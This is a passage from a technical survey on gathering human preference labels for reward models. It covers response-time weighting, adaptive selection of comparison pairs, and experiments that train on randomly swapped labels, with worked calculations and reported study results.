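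| Weight | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

The method works even if every rater makes only one choice and nobody records who they are. It needs the value of *a*, which it estimates from the fastest responses.

In simulations, the error of this estimate kept falling as the data grew, while the error of the Bradley–Terry estimate levelled off. Echenique and colleagues also tested the method on real response times from the same money experiment as the 2025 paper, with 98 people and 13,793 choices. They estimated each person's preferences separately, averaged them, and then tried to recover this average from pooled, anonymous choices. The cosine similarity to the target, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction, was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993–0.994 without them, which means the error fell from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6. This is a large relative improvement, but the error was already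 small and the task had only two features.

The method makes two assumptions that would be risky in preference labelling. The first is that all raters are equally cautious. If some raters are simply quick, the method counts their speed as strong preference and gives them more weight in the average. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for unequal caution, but checking for it requires several choices from the same person and a record of who made them. The second assumption is that the fastest responses are real decisions. In a setting like their simulation, with a = 1.25 and 5,000 choices, if 1% of responses were accidental clicks that took a thirtieth of the average decision time, the estimate of a would fall to about 0.5.

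Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to help a model predict a new person's next choice from a few earlier ones, without retraining. They prove that a simple one-layer model can't always do this from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, and argue that adding response times solves the problem. They report experiments on simulated and real human decisions.

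The proof shows less about choice data than Sun and colleagues suggest. Their model cannot recover the person's preferences from choices alone because it can apply only a fixed linear rule to a summary of the choices, and the relationship between that summary and the preferences is curved. Ordinary logistic regression on the same choices would recover the preferences given enough data. Response times help because the ratio of mean choice to mean response time is linear in v, so a linear model can use it.

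### Ranking times instead of measuring them

All these methods assume a known relationship between response time and v. *ResponseRank* assumes only that, among similar comparisons, faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. It sorts comparisons into groups, for example by rater, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. The reward model then learns to give faster choices larger score differences.

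Suppose a group contains two comparisons. Let g₁ be the chosen answer's lead in the faster one and g₂ its lead in the slower one. The loss is

−log[e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1)] − log[e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1)]

If the faster choice has a lead of 2 and the slower one a lead of 1, the loss is 0.72. If the leads are swapped, the loss is 1.53. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases. With only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss, so a collector can mix pairs with and without times.

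The first tests used simulated choices and times from five artificial raters who worked at different speeds. ResponseRank needed 61–83% of the data to match the Bradley–Terry model. The gain was smallest when a drift-diffusion process generated the times. In that case, with all 50 training pairs, ResponseRank's accuracy on new pairs was 77.7%, compared with 76.3% for Bradley–Terry. The gain depended on grouping the times by rater. When the method ranked all five raters' times together, accuracy fell to 69.9%, well below the result without any times.

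The test on real response times used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 annotators compared pairs of model answers. Four people judged each pair, and the software recorded how long each person took. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model 30 times under each condition, using one randomly selected judgment per pair. They grouped the times by annotator and by text length. They scored the trained models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

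| Information used to rank the comparisons | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% | ±1.0 |
| Response time | 47.2% | ±2.0 |
| Random order | 47.7% | ±1.7 |
| Annotator's own strength label | 53.2% | ±1.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% | ±0.9 |

Real response times were no more useful than random ones, and using them was worse than leaving them out. On held-out MultiPref pairs, real times and random order also performed about equally, at 72.4% and 72.2%. The ranking method improved the reward model when the ranking came from agreement among annotators, so the method isn't the problem. Strength labels, the obvious alternative to response times, also did better than times, although their lead over the Bradley–Terry model could be due to chance.

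Correlations in the dataset suggest an explanation. For a typical annotator, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among annotators, a proxy for the true strength of preference. Response time therefore explained less than 1% of the variation in agreement. The recorded time also included labeling the strength of the preference, judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and justifying the answers, so it did not isolate the time taken to choose.

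### What the clock includes when people read

Even if the clock stopped at the moment of choice, the measured time would include reading. To see how much this matters, suppose a choice between equally good answers takes 5 seconds after reading, so that pairs with v = 2 take 2.4 seconds and pairs with v = 4 take 1.2. The table gives the number of judgments of each kind needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

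| What the collector measures | Judgments of each kind |
|---|---|
| Decision time alone | 17 |
| Decision time plus reading time that varies by 5 seconds | 310 |
| Choices alone | 450 |
| Decision time plus reading time that varies by 20 seconds | 4,700 |

"Varies by" means the standard deviation. In this example, times are more informative than choices only if the collector can keep unexplained variation in reading time below about 6 seconds. That seems hard for long answers, since people skim, reread and stop to check facts.

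Li and colleagues found that leaving the non-decision time in the data hardly affected their results. But they assumed this time was constant for each person, which is reasonable when the options are familiar or can be understood at a glance. Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks it may depend on the text.

Subtracting a reading time also assumes that people read first and decide afterwards. A rater who finds an obvious mistake in the first line may decide before reaching the second answer and skip the rest. The basic model also assumes that evidence arrives at a constant rate, but evidence from a text arrives in the order of its sentences. If a collector kept the buttons locked until raters had read both answers, the time between unlocking and choosing might measure little more than how long it takes to move the mouse.

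Interruptions and lapses affect the two families of methods in opposite ways. Suppose a rater has v = 1 and a = 1, and an interruption adds 10 units of time to 5% of decisions. The mean time rises from 0.76 to 1.26, and the estimated v falls from 1 to 0.60. Interruptions distort a method that uses only the order of the times less, because an interruption can at most move a comparison to the bottom of its group.

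The ratio is safer when lapses are very fast. If a rater clicks at random on 10% of pairs without taking time to decide, the mean choice and the mean decision time both fall by 10%, so their ratio stays the same. In a choice-only fit, as described earlier, lapses shrink the large gaps. A method that ranks times treats these random clicks as the rater's strongest preferences. The *ResponseRank* paper suggests that something similar may have happened in MultiPref, where fast, careless annotators may have looked like people with strong preferences when the researchers didn't group the times by annotator.

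A position habit can also look like a strong preference. The drift-diffusion model can represent this habit as a starting point closer to one boundary. If the answers are equally good, a = 1 and the evidence starts at 0.5 instead of 0, the rater picks the favoured side 75% of the time. Those choices take 0.58 units of time on average, while choices for the other side take 1.25. Counterbalancing cancels the direction of this error, as it does for choices.

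The basic model also predicts that right and wrong choices for a given pair take equally long on average, which collectors can check. In some difficult laboratory tasks, however, errors are faster. Psychologists account for this by letting the model's starting point vary from trial to trial, and the general method of Echenique, Fallah and Jordan can include this variation.

Speed can also change for reasons unrelated to preference. Raters get faster with practice, as the students who labelled tweets in Setswana did, and they may hurry when they are bored or paid per task. Some choices are slow because the person cares a great deal about both options, for different reasons.

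### Remedies and tests

Researchers have proposed remedies for most of these problems, but have tried only some of them on real annotation logs:

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compare times only within one rater | Differences in speed | MultiPref: correlation with agreement went from −0.05 to −0.08, little effect on training |
| Compare only texts of similar length | Reading time | MultiPref: correlation weakened to −0.05, no clear gain |
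| Use only the order of the times, in groups of two | Interruptions and noise | MultiPref: no better than random order |
| Use a loss that tolerates errors in the time estimates | Unknown non-decision time | Simulated times |
| Limit the influence of very long times | Extreme times | Mathematical analysis by Sawarni and colleagues |
| Track eye movements | Inattention | Suggested by Li and colleagues |
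| Ask for a choice and nothing else | Time spent on other questions | Suggested in *ResponseRank* |

Grouping by length weakened the correlation because longer texts tended to produce slightly less agreement. The response times contained little information about preference strength, and part of it came from text length, which the collector can measure without timing responses.

The last remedy is the most promising because it would remove the clearest fault in the MultiPref times. A collector who also wants explanations or strength labels could record when the rater makes the choice, then ask for them on a later screen. The clock should start when both answers are fully visible, or else the measurement will include the time the software takes to display them.

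Logging response times takes little effort, but training on them is worthwhile only if they predict something about preference in the same project. The collector can test this directly by showing some pairs twice. For each rater, the collector divides the first judgments into a faster and a slower half, among texts of similar length, and compares how often the rater makes the same choice again. If fast choices reflect strong preferences, the rater should repeat them more often. With about 330 repeats in each half, there is an 80% chance of detecting a difference between repeat rates of 75% and 65%. The second showing should reverse the order of the answers. Otherwise, if a rater reads some pairs carefully but quickly clicks on the left for others, those quick clicks could be mistaken for strong preferences because the rater repeats them.

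If the response times pass the checks, the collector can train one reward model with the real times and another with each rater's times shuffled among that rater's choices. Any improvement that remains with the shuffled times must come from the training method, not the times.

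## Choosing which pair to show next

Data collectors can learn more from each judgment by using the answers so far to choose the next pair. This is called adaptive selection, or active learning in machine learning. Psychophysicists have worked this way for decades, because a fixed list of trials includes many stimuli that are far too easy or too hard.

### From staircases to information

The simplest adaptive method is a staircase. In the experiment with weights, the experimenter starts with a large difference between the cylinders, reduces it after two right answers in a row and increases it after each mistake. The difference settles where the person has a 50% chance of giving two right answers in a row, which means each answer has a 71% chance of being right (0.71² ≈ 0.5). For the person in the earlier example, that difference is a little over 3 grams.

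A staircase uses only the last few answers. In 1983 Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published QUEST, which uses every answer so far. QUEST keeps a probability for every possible threshold, updates them after each answer and shows the stimulus at the most probable threshold. It assumes the experimenter already knows the slope of the psychometric function. Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler's psi method (1999) estimates the threshold and the slope together. Before each trial, it calculates which stimulus would leave the least uncertainty about both, on average, and shows that one. Kontsevich and Tyler needed fewer than 30 trials for a good estimate of the threshold but about 300 for an equally precise estimate of the slope.

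Later methods handle stimuli with several properties, such as the frequency and loudness of a tone. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) found that rules that consider only the uncertainty at the next stimulus tend to pick stimuli at the edges of the range. Rules that calculate how an answer would change the estimates everywhere chose stimuli near the threshold instead. The same applies to pairs of model outputs, because one comparison can also improve the estimated scores of outputs the rater didn't see.

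### One Bayesian step

Suppose a collector wants to score a new answer by comparing it with reference answers whose scores are known, and the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with s = 1.

1. **Prior.** The collector thinks the new answer's score is 0, 2 or 4, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%.
2. **Expected information.** For each reference answer, the collector calculates how uncertain the choice is, then subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the new answer's score were known. Against a reference worth 2, the new answer wins 12%, 50% or 88% of the time, depending on its score, and 50% on average. A 50–50 choice has an uncertainty of 1 bit. The average uncertainty with a known score is 0.76 bits, so the expected information is 0.24 bits.
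3. **Answer.** The rater compares the two and picks the new answer.
4. **Update.** The collector multiplies each prior probability by the chance of that choice and rescales. The probabilities become 6%, 50% and 44%.

| Score of the reference answer | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the new answer wins, before the first choice | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| Expected information, before the first choice | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
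| Expected information, after the update | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The best reference at first is the one with a score of 2. After the update, it is the one with a score of 3, because the new answer now looks better. The reference with a score of 5 is a poor choice both times because it would probably win whatever the new answer's score is.

### What a close pair adds

Once the collector knows the gap approximately, a simpler formula is enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information one judgment gives about the gap (the Fisher information) is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. It is 0.25 at a tie and 0.09 when p = 0.9. After n judgments, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 1 / √(n · p(1 − p)). Reducing that error to 0.2 takes 100 judgments of a tied pair but 278 of a pair with p = 0.9.

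Lapses reduce the information to

[(1 − λ) · F(1 − F)]² / (P(1 − P))

where F is the probability for an attentive rater and P is the probability with lapses included. With λ = 0.10, this gives:

| Score gap | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information without lapses | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| Information with 10% lapses | 0.203 | 0.151 | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| Share lost | 19% | 23% | 36% | 56% | 77% |

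The loss is greater on easy pairs because attentive raters rarely pick the worse answer there. At a gap of 3, more than half of the choices of the worse answer are lapses, which carry no information about the gap.

### Why close pairs are not enough

The gap is only one of the unknown quantities in the choice equation, so these figures are not enough reason to show only close pairs. The next table shows how informative a judgment is about each quantity, again with 10% lapses. In each row, 100 is the value for the most informative possible pair. The sensitivity row assumes that other raters' choices have already fixed the scores.

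| Score gap | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, or position offset | 100 | 75 | 33 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Sensitivity (1/s) | 0 | 56 | 100 | 66 | 24 | 0 |
| Lapse rate | 0 | 5 | 21 | 46 | 71 | 99 |

Close pairs reveal almost nothing about raters' lapses or sensitivity, because every rater chooses A half the time on a tie. About 400 very easy pairs, spread over a group of raters, would be enough to estimate a 10% lapse rate to within about four percentage points.

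To learn a score and a sensitivity together, the collector can compromise by comparing a new answer equally often with a reference that is g points worse and one that is g points better. Without lapses, the information is p(1 − p) about the new answer's score and g² · p(1 − p) about sensitivity. The product of the two is largest at g = 1.54, where the new answer beats the weaker reference 82% of the time and the stronger one 18% of the time. With any g from 1 to 2, the collector needs at most 14% more judgments for the same combined precision.

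Close pairs are best for measuring a position offset, but the offset also affects their labels the most. With b = 0.2 and 10% lapses, moving an answer into the favoured position raises its chance of winning by 9 percentage points at a tie and by less than 1 at a gap of 4. A collector who selects close pairs therefore gets more labels that depend on position. Selection software may also list the answer with the higher estimated score first, so the collector has to shuffle the order after selecting the pair.

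### Pairs for a model that learns from features

A reward model doesn't estimate a separate score for every answer. It computes scores from features of the text, so the collector wants to learn the weight of each feature. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, work out what this means for choosing pairs. If d is the list of differences between two answers' features, the pair contributes

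p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

to a table of information about all the weights. Two copies of the same answer are a perfect tie, but every difference is zero and the pair contributes nothing. With one feature of weight 1, the gap equals d and the information is d² · p(1 − p), which is largest at a gap of 2.4. A rater would choose the better answer in such a pair 92% of the time.

When a model scores answers on many features, two answers can differ greatly and still have similar scores, for example when one is more accurate and the other is better written. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend pairs with varied features and moderate score gaps. Their method selects the batch of pairs that maximizes the determinant of the information matrix, a standard criterion called D-optimality, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible.

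### Easy questions and informative questions

Robotics researchers have debated whether informative questions have to be hard for people to answer. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) give the example of a self-driving car that knows its owner's preferred merging speed is between 20 and 30 miles per hour. To halve the range, the car could ask whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, but the owner can't tell these speeds apart, so the answer would be close to random.

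Volume removal, a popular method that selects the question expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions, tends to produce such questions. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that showing the same robot movement twice is an optimal choice under this method, because it favors pairs with a 50–50 predicted answer, whatever the reason for the even split.

Expected information does check. Suppose the collector thinks that either A leads by g or B leads by g, and that both are equally likely. The predicted choice is 50–50 whatever g is, but the information is not:

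| Lead of the better answer, g | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information (bits) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

The best pair to show is one the rater can judge confidently but the collector can't predict the answer to. For example, some people strongly prefer short replies and others detailed ones, so a collector who knows nothing about a new user learns a lot by asking which they prefer. Comparing a good answer with an off-topic one is just as easy for the rater, but the collector already knows the result.

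Such questions become scarce as the estimates improve. Once the collector knows every gap to within about 0.3, only close pairs have an uncertain winner. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, choosing questions by expected information reduced wrong answers especially among the early questions, which is consistent with this. The argument for easy questions is therefore strongest when the collector is learning one person's tastes from a few comparisons, and weaker when the collector is refining scores already estimated fairly well from thousands of labels.

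Bıyık and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop asking questions. The collector sets the minimum information that would make each question worth asking, and stops when no remaining question is expected to provide its minimum.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021) took a different approach to the dispute in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. They consider someone who must decide, for instance, whether to quarantine a traveller who may be infected. Suppose q is the probability of infection, c is the loss from a needless quarantine, and 1 − c is the loss from a missed infection. The best policy is then to quarantine when q is at least c. To learn c, an observer needs to see decisions on cases with q just above and just below c.

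Laidlaw and Russell proved that if the facts are always certain, no number of decisions reveals c. Everyone quarantines travellers who are definitely infected and lets the others go, whatever weight they give to the two mistakes. When the facts are uncertain, the number of decisions that is enough to find c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, is

log(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

Here p_c is the density of cases near the boundary. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and cases spread evenly between 0 and 1, this comes to 74 decisions. If cases near the boundary are a fifth as common, the number rises to 369.

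The result concerns uncertainty about facts, and the decision maker in the proof applies the boundary without noise, so it doesn't establish that raters should see answers they can barely distinguish. But the reasoning carries over to trade-offs between qualities. A rater's choice shows how they weigh safety against helpfulness when one answer is safer and the other is more helpful. If one answer is both safer and more helpful, nearly everyone will choose it, so the choice won't show how a rater weighs the two.

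### Results with simulated raters

Most tests of adaptive selection use simulated raters. *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020) introduces ASAP, a method for scoring a fixed set of items, such as images with different kinds of distortion. ASAP applies the Bayesian step described above to many candidate pairs. After the answers come in, it updates the scores of all items, while most earlier methods updated only the two items in the pair. Each batch of pairs includes every item at least once. Without this restriction, the method compared some items much more often than others and its results got worse.

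With 200 simulated items, ASAP reached a given accuracy after 7,065 comparisons, a third fewer than the 10,550 needed by the next best method. With 20 items and five seconds per comparison, ASAP took 40 minutes and the other method took two hours. Mikhailiuk and colleagues compared ASAP with other adaptive methods and not with random selection, so these figures don't show how much work a collector would save by switching from random pairs. The saving would probably be small when all the items are similar, because ASAP then compared all pairs about equally often.

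Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, did include random selection. They simulated listeners comparing 8, 16 or 32 sounds, using six procedures:

- Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairs, and sometimes worse.
- A procedure that selected pairs by expected information gave the most reliable scores overall.
- A new procedure that paired sounds with similar current scores gave the best rankings, and its scores were about as accurate.
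- When choices were very noisy, simple sorting methods could beat selection by expected information.

In the noisy example that Webb and Picinali plot, 30% of the choices were reversed, which is equivalent to a 60% lapse rate. That is far worse than a collector should tolerate, but the explanation they suggest also applies to milder cases. Expected information is calculated from a model of the rater, so it can mislead when the choices are noisier than the model predicts.

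For reward models, Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using features from three language models and labels from existing reward models. With the D-optimal methods, reward models learned to rank answers from fewer labels than with the others, and results varied less from run to run. Selecting the pairs with predictions closest to 50–50 was less effective. The D-optimal methods worked better with smaller batches, since the model could be updated more often.

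Other simulations are less favourable to adaptive selection. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) learned rewards for simulated control tasks from error-free labels. They measured the model's uncertainty either by training several reward models (an ensemble) and checking where they disagreed, or by switching off random parts of a single model (dropout) and checking how its predictions changed. The table shows five tasks on which a good reward function makes a clear difference. A score of 100 matches training with the true reward.

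| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble disagreement | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 88 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 53 |
| Running robot | 96 | 114 | 84 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 86 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 105 | 49 |

Random selection did best on merging traffic. Selecting pairs by dropout disagreement did worse than random selection on four of the five tasks, although it used the same kind of labels. Each task had only three runs, so the difference on any one task is uncertain, but dropout disagreement did worse than random selection on 11 of the paper's 16 tasks.

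*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested five ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions in each run. Expected information was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random pairs with all five. Rules based on disagreement between models or on 50–50 predictions sometimes did worse than random pairs. The raters in these tests followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which is the best case for a method that relies on it.

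### Selecting pairs for a guaranteed result

Near-ties take many judgments to resolve, so a collector needs to know when to leave them. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to predict the better answer in every pair. Their simpler method gives each estimated gap a margin of error, subtracts the size of the gap from the margin, and shows the pair with the largest result:

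| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

A rule that reduces the largest uncertainty would show pair A, although its winner is already clear. A rule that picks the smallest gap would show pair C, and Zhao and Jun's rule shows pair B.

Zhao and Jun prove that their rule needs fewer labels in a simple case with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. Methods that keep all the margins equally small need labels in proportion to d/ε², because they keep sampling every pair. Zhao and Jun's rule needs d + 1/ε². Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 labels versus 200 for 100 pairs and ε = 0.1.

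A second, more elaborate method is guaranteed, with high probability, to find the better answer in every pair, and the number of labels it needs depends on how hard those particular pairs are. The proof assumes that the choice model is correct and that no pair is exactly tied. It also requires the collector to ask all the selected questions again and fit the final model only to the new answers. The first answers determined which pairs came next, and the statistical bound holds only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the answers used in the fit.

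Zhao and Jun also tested this method on 100 simulated pairs, 60 easy and 40 hard. The hard pairs all differed in the same direction in feature space. Choosing the smallest estimated gap did worst of the six methods compared, because it kept selecting the hard pairs, which gave little information about the other features. Even the winners of many easy pairs remained uncertain. Showing only close pairs can therefore work badly even without lapses or careless raters.

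### Results with human answers

Bıyık and colleagues ran the only one of these preference experiments in which recruited participants answered questions that an algorithm chose. Fifteen people compared simulated driving and throwing movements, and 12 compared movements of a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by expected information, in random order and without knowing which method chose each question.

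Participants rated the questions chosen by expected information as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also said less often that they couldn't tell the two movements apart, though this difference was statistically reliable only in the simulated tasks. When they later watched movements based on what each method had learned, they preferred those from the expected-information method (p < 0.05).

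The study shows that expected information beats a method with a known flaw, but it didn't include random questions, so it can't show whether expected information beats random selection. In the paper's simulations, raters made only slightly fewer mistakes on questions chosen by expected information than on random ones.

Bıyık and colleagues tested an "about equal" option only in simulation, so how real participants would use it is unknown. They modelled ties using Rao and Kupper's rule with a boundary of 1, which assumes that people call 46% of evenly matched pairs equal. The option reduced wrong answers and improved learning with volume removal, partly because a pair of identical movements was no longer an optimal question. Choosing pairs by expected information still led to faster learning, with or without the option.

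In other studies, the algorithm selects a pair and then looks up a choice that someone has already made. Mikhailiuk and colleagues drew answers at random from the recorded win rates of images and videos, and ASAP again gave the most accurate scores. Zhao and Jun used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with features from a fixed language model. Averaged over 50 runs, their simpler method predicted held-out human choices better than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved little. Choosing the pair with the smallest estimated gap started slowly but eventually almost caught up.

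Two differences may explain why Zhao and Jun's weak result for D-optimal selection seems to conflict with Shen and colleagues' findings. Zhao and Jun say their version did not use the labels it collected, whereas Shen and colleagues recalculated p after every batch. Zhao and Jun also counted correctly predicted choices, while Shen and colleagues measured how well the model ranked many answers to the same prompt.

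Zhao and Jun then used the trained models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models judged the picks, and on average they favoured Zhao and Jun's method over all five alternatives. Some of the differences could be due to chance. The comparison also relied on AI judges, so it doesn't show that people would prefer the selected answers.

In a pilot study by Shin and colleagues, six people each labelled 100 random pairs, and the algorithm then selected from these labels. Ensemble disagreement performed best on the maze task, scoring 122.6, compared with 134.6 for training on the true reward. None of the five methods Zhou and Biyik tested predicted crowd-sourced human labels well. They attribute this to differences in preferences between annotators, which a model of a single annotator can't represent.

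Replayed answers contain real mistakes and disagreements, so they are better evidence than simulated ones. But the original raters saw an ordinary mixture of pairs, so the replays can't show how people would behave if an algorithm gave them one close pair after another.

### Raters who see only hard pairs

Close pairs take longer to judge. But with the decision times given earlier for the drift-diffusion model (a = 1), a tied pair still gives more information per unit of time than a pair with a gap of 2 (0.25 compared with 0.14). Including reading time would bring this comparison closer to the per-judgment figures, because the rater has to read both answers in either case.

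Fatigue or boredom could cancel the advantage of close pairs. With a 10% lapse rate, a pair with a gap of 1 gives 0.151 units of information. A tied pair gives 0.25 · (1 − λ)², where λ is the lapse rate, and this falls below 0.151 once λ exceeds 22%. If showing only close pairs raises the lapse rate from 10% to more than 22%, somewhat easier pairs would have been more informative. None of the studies above measured this change. A collector could measure it by randomly assigning some raters only close pairs and the others a mixture, then comparing lapses on a few very easy pairs included in both groups' sessions.

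An adaptive project also makes large differences rare, so raters' boundaries for "much better" may drift, as described earlier.

Some close pairs aren't worth resolving. Making the estimated gap twice its standard error takes about 20 judgments if the true gap is 1 but 1,600 if it is 0.1. A reward model that gets the second pair the wrong way round has made a much smaller mistake. More labels don't help much either when a pair is close because raters disagree. After 400 evenly split judgments, the collector knows the average gap to within a standard error of 0.1, and another judgment is expected to add only about 0.002 bits. A rule based on expected information would move on, but a rule that looks for 50–50 predictions would keep choosing the same pair. (Wrong labels on close pairs can also affect training, which the next section takes up.)

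### When each question depends on earlier answers

In an adaptive project, a mistaken label also changes which pairs come next. Suppose the collector is 95% sure that A leads B by 4 and gives a 5% chance to B leading A by 4. The rater then clicks on B by accident. If the model doesn't allow for lapses, the probability that B is better jumps from 5% to 74%. If it assumes a 10% lapse rate, the probability rises to 43%. Either way, the collector will probably collect more judgments on a pair that was already settled, but if the model ignores lapses, the collector may also start comparing B with much better answers.

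An incorrect noise model can do similar harm even without accidental responses. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, pairs selected using dropout were worse than pairs selected at random, even though every label was correct, so the uncertainty estimates were at fault. If the model omits the position offset b and the answers are always shown in the same order, the pairs it identifies as ties will actually differ by b. Close pairs also provide almost no information about lapses or sensitivity, so the algorithm may never collect the data that would expose the model's error.

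The order in which raters see pairs can also affect their judgments. An adaptive algorithm may show one person the same answer several times in a row, or a long run of unusually good answers. In psychophysics, experimenters often run several staircases at once and switch between them at random so that the person can't predict the next stimulus. A preference project can similarly select a batch of pairs, shuffle it and distribute it among many raters. The batch may be slightly out of date by the time the last labels arrive, but the sequence each rater sees then doesn't depend on their own previous choices.

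Selecting close pairs also makes raters look less reliable than they are. Two people who share the same preferences and judge independently agree 79% of the time on pairs with a gap of 2, but only 50% of the time on ties. As the algorithm finds closer pairs, agreement will fall even if the raters are as careful as before. The collector should therefore choose some pairs at random throughout the project and record which ones they are. These pairs show whether the raters have changed and provide a fair test set for the reward model. The collector can also train one model on the random pairs and another on an equal number of selected pairs to see whether adaptive selection helps.

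## Training experiments with wrong or noisy labels

Lapses, position habits and misclicks produce wrong labels, but wrong labels do harm only if they change the model trained on them. To measure the harm, researchers usually reverse some of the labels in an existing dataset and train a model on it. These experiments show how a known kind of error affects a model, but not which errors real raters make.

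### Reversing labels at random

Besides the choice-blindness experiment, Wu trained 56 reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has 160,800 training pairs. They started from two language models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs, then tested every reward model on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs. At 50%, the training labels are coin tosses. For the smaller model, the results were:

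| Labels swapped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 17.4 |

The last fall took accuracy down to chance, so accuracy must have been about 67% without swaps. Wu also measured the margin, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged over the test pairs. In curves fitted to the results, the smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. Wu concludes that most of the damage doesn't show up in accuracy, the usual check on a reward model.

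Accuracy holds up because the better answer still wins most comparisons after random swaps. If raters choose it 80% of the time, swapping 30% of the labels at random lowers its share to 62%. With unlimited data, the model would rank the two answers correctly at any swap rate below 50%. Random swaps still waste data, because each label carries less information. On close pairs, a swap rate of ε reduces that information to (1 − 2ε)² of its original value, which is 64% at a swap rate of 10% and 16% at 30%. Wu's dataset with 30% swapped labels therefore held about as much information as 26,000 of the original pairs.

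Losing that much data may do little harm, because reward models improve slowly as data grow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. The smaller models then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each request. The large model scored the picked answers, and the improvement in their scores grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training choices.

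The researchers also repeated the experiment with choices drawn at random according to the Bradley–Terry model. This changed 33.6% of the labels, but the same kind of curve fitted well. For the smallest model, it explained 95% of the variation, compared with 99% before. The good fit shows that more data continued to help, but not that the noisy labels were as useful as the others. Unlike Wu's swaps, these changed labels fall mostly on close pairs and occur exactly as often as the usual loss assumes, so they help the model learn how large each gap is.

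### A smaller margin may be correct

A good reward model should be less confident when its dataset contains more contradictory labels. Suppose one answer leads by 1, so that raters choose it 73% of the time. After 16.3% of the labels are swapped, it wins 66% of them, which corresponds to a lead of 0.64. A model that predicts a lead of 0.64 fits its training labels correctly.

If a model's scores match the win rates in its training labels, randomly swapping a fraction ε of the labels shrinks every score gap to at most 1 − 2ε of its original size. The margin should therefore halve by the time 25% of the labels are swapped. The smaller model's margin halved earlier, at 16.3%. Its accuracy of 67% suggests that most of its gaps were small, and for small gaps a well-calibrated model would have kept about 60–65% of its margin at that rate, instead of 50%. Most of the decline therefore looks like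 calibration, and the rest looks like lost signal.

With 32.6% of the labels swapped, the larger model kept half its margin, when it should have kept at most 35%. Wu takes its slower decline as a sign that greater capacity makes models more robust, but it could also mean that the model was more confident than its labels justified. Both calculations assume that the models trained on unswapped labels were well calibrated, which Wu doesn't report.

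### Picking the best of 64 answers

Halving every score wouldn't change which answer scores highest, so a test based on picking answers doesn't depend on calibration. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 requests, then took the answer each reward model scored highest among 1 to 64 of them. A reward model trained on the unswapped labels then scored the chosen answers. Picking the best of 64 raised this score by 0.335 when the picking model was trained with no labels swapped, and by about zero when 50% were swapped. The gain declined gradually in between.

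The scores that each reward model assigned to its own picks rose as the number of candidates grew, even for the model trained on coin tosses. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. It is a useful warning about monitoring a system with its own reward model, but the rise is what we should expect from picking the highest score. The highest of 64 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

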